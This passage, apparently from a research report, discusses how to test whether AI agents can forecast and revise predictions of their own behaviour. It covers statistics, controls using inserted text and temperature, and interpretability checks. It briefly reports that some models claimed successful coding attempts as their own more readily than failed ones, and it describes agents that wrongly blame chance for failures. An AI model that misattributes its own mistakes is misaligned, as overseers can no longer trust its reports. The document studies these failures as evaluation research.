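runs. For 2% and 5%, this comes to about 230. A 90% chance of detection takes about 340. The formula relies on an approximation that is rough at such low rates, so these figures are minimums. When both rates have to be measured, for instance before and after training, each needs about 590 runs. Telling 2% from 40% is far easier, and ten runs are usually enough.

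In the worked case, even 200 runs aren't enough to show which forecast is better. The 15% forecast is more accurate than the 2% forecast if the true rate is above 8.5%, the midpoint between them, and 12 Bs in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 10%. Testers therefore need to use many prompts and judge the model by its average performance across them.

### Outputs picked for being rare

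Suppose testers run 100 prompts 50 times each, and every prompt has a true B rate of 2%. By chance, about two of the prompts will produce four or more Bs, a measured rate of at least 8%. If the testers choose those two prompts as examples of failed self-predictions and score the model against the same runs, an incorrect forecast of 8% will score much better than the correct forecast of 2%. In new runs, the rate will on average return to 2%. This effect, called regression to the mean, is the reason for the second set of 200 runs.

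The model also needs to know how the testers picked the output. In the earlier example, one B raised the probability that the self-model was wrong from 5% to 51%, but that update is correct only if the testers decided in advance to show that run. If they searched 200 runs for a B, they would probably have found one even if the self-model was right, so the probability should hardly change.

Testers can check whether a model takes into account how an output was found. In separate conversations, they can show it two similar outputs that went against its prediction, one from a first run and one they searched for, and truthfully describe how they got each. If the model revises its self-model by the same amount both times, it is reacting only to how odd the output looks.

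### Controls

Another model should read the same material and forecast the first model's behaviour. If it does equally well, the first model succeeded by using evidence that anyone could read. Blandfort and Pawar ran a version of this control in which six models read records of their own and one another's behaviour. The models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.24 with behaviour when they read their own records and 0.25 when they read another model's.

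In some trials, the testers should insert B into the agent's reply themselves. If the log shows that they did, the agent should not change its forecast. Without a log, the agent should treat a one-word insertion like an unlikely draw of its own, since it can't tell the two apart.

Models can sometimes detect longer insertions. When Wang and colleagues inserted text that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's preferences and asked whether the model had written it, the model identified 9–35% of the insertions and never denied writing a genuine reply. In one experiment, Claude used hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident as a clue to who had written the messages. Anthropic's models also detected inserted reasoning much more often after a different model had rephrased it. The best text to insert is therefore a genuine B from another run of the same agent, passed through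 the same software. Some models were also more likely to claim successful coding attempts as their own than failed ones, so an agent might attribute B to an insertion simply because B was a mistake.

Changing the temperature tests whether the agent understands what chance can explain. An agent that knows the temperature should adjust its forecast, and it should be slower to blame chance for a B at 0.5 than at 1.5. For longer replies, testers should measure the rate again at each setting, because the effect of temperature can build up over a reply and the earlier single-token calculation misses this. *From Simulation to Enaction* reports that the base version of Llama stayed about equally uncertain throughout a text at temperature 1 but grew more certain as it went on at lower temperatures.

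### What each failure would look like

Suppose the log again contains one B in 50 runs. The table shows how different kinds of agent would respond to four Bs in the first ten new runs, and to a single B recorded in the log as caused by the testers.

| Pattern | Forecast after four Bs in ten | Response to the inserted B | Unrelated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound revision | About 8% | Blames the insertion and stays at 2% | Stay the same |
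| Learned apology | 2%, with an admission of error | Makes the same apology and stays at 2% | Stay the same |
| Always blaming chance | 2%, with "an unlikely draw" as the cause | Blames chance and stays at 2% | Stay the same |
| Wholesale revision | Far above 8% | Raises its forecast anyway | Change too |
| No revision | 2%, with no admission of error | Stays at 2% | Stay the same |

Three of the failures produce the same forecasts, so testers can tell them apart only by the causes the agent gives. A single B would be even less informative, because it justifies only a small rise. If the agent had a long log, testers who saw only that trial could mistake its good judgement for stubbornness.

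Chance is often the right explanation, so an agent that always blames it can go undetected. The clearest test is to run the agent at temperature 0 on a prompt that produces B every time. Temperature 0 involves no random draw, so "an unlikely draw" can't be the cause.

The table follows Ackerman's method of listing rival strategies and working out what each would produce. In the game about wrong answers, a model that can't anticipate its own answer might still change it more often by choosing at random, picking something implausible or making its choice noisier. An earlier report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, checked these possibilities in four models. When the models changed an answer, they picked their original second choice 44–73% of the time, compared with about one in three by chance, so they weren't picking implausible options. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 were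 less certain in the game than before it, which fits with added noise. Of the 17 models in Ackerman's later study, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that none of the rival strategies could explain.

### What interpretability could add

All these measures concern behaviour. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help show whether a forecast depends on the same internal processes as the behaviour it describes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this in Qwen3-8B. They trained the model to predict whether removing a hint would change its answer to a question. They also penalised changes in its ordinary answers, to keep its behaviour close to what it was before training.

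The model's behaviour changed slightly anyway. On questions where its old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though its training examples described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, its predictions fitted the old behaviour better. This check would suit any model trained in self-prediction, because of the moving-target problem described in the previous section.

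Guo and colleagues then copied internal activity from one question to another, at many points in the model, and measured the effect on both the answer and the prediction. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because the request for a prediction contains the question, so anything that disturbs how the model processes the question can affect both. The difference between the two models is therefore better evidence than the 0.89 alone.

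A similar experiment could test revision. After the agent raises its forecast for B, researchers could change the internal activity that makes B more or less likely and see whether the forecast changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the agent may have worked out the new number from the log, much as an outside reader would. Internal traces of surprise could also help test the claim that B was an unlikely draw, but recorded token probabilities test it more directly.

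### Why a good score would not show inner access

An agent could pass every part of the proposed test without access to its own internal states. It would only need to count the Bs in its log, read who wrote each part of the log, and apply the formula. Such an agent would still be useful and trustworthy on this task.

Removing the log doesn't settle the matter either. Singh and colleagues found that, in the introspection tests they studied, a simple classifier that saw only a basic numerical representation of the input did as well as the model, so the prompt alone must have contained enough information to succeed. They also discuss an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different features. The weights the models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights their choices revealed. The models couldn't have guessed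 the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and they couldn't look back at their choices, because those were in separate conversations. But the training might have taught the models a fact about their preferences, which they then recalled without observing any decision.

Even a model that predicts its own behaviour better than other models do may not be distinguishing itself from them. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions and asked them to predict a named model's scores, the predictions correlated slightly more with the predicting model's own behaviour (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21). Reading the questions probably led each model to work out its own response, which then influenced its prediction whichever model it was asked about.
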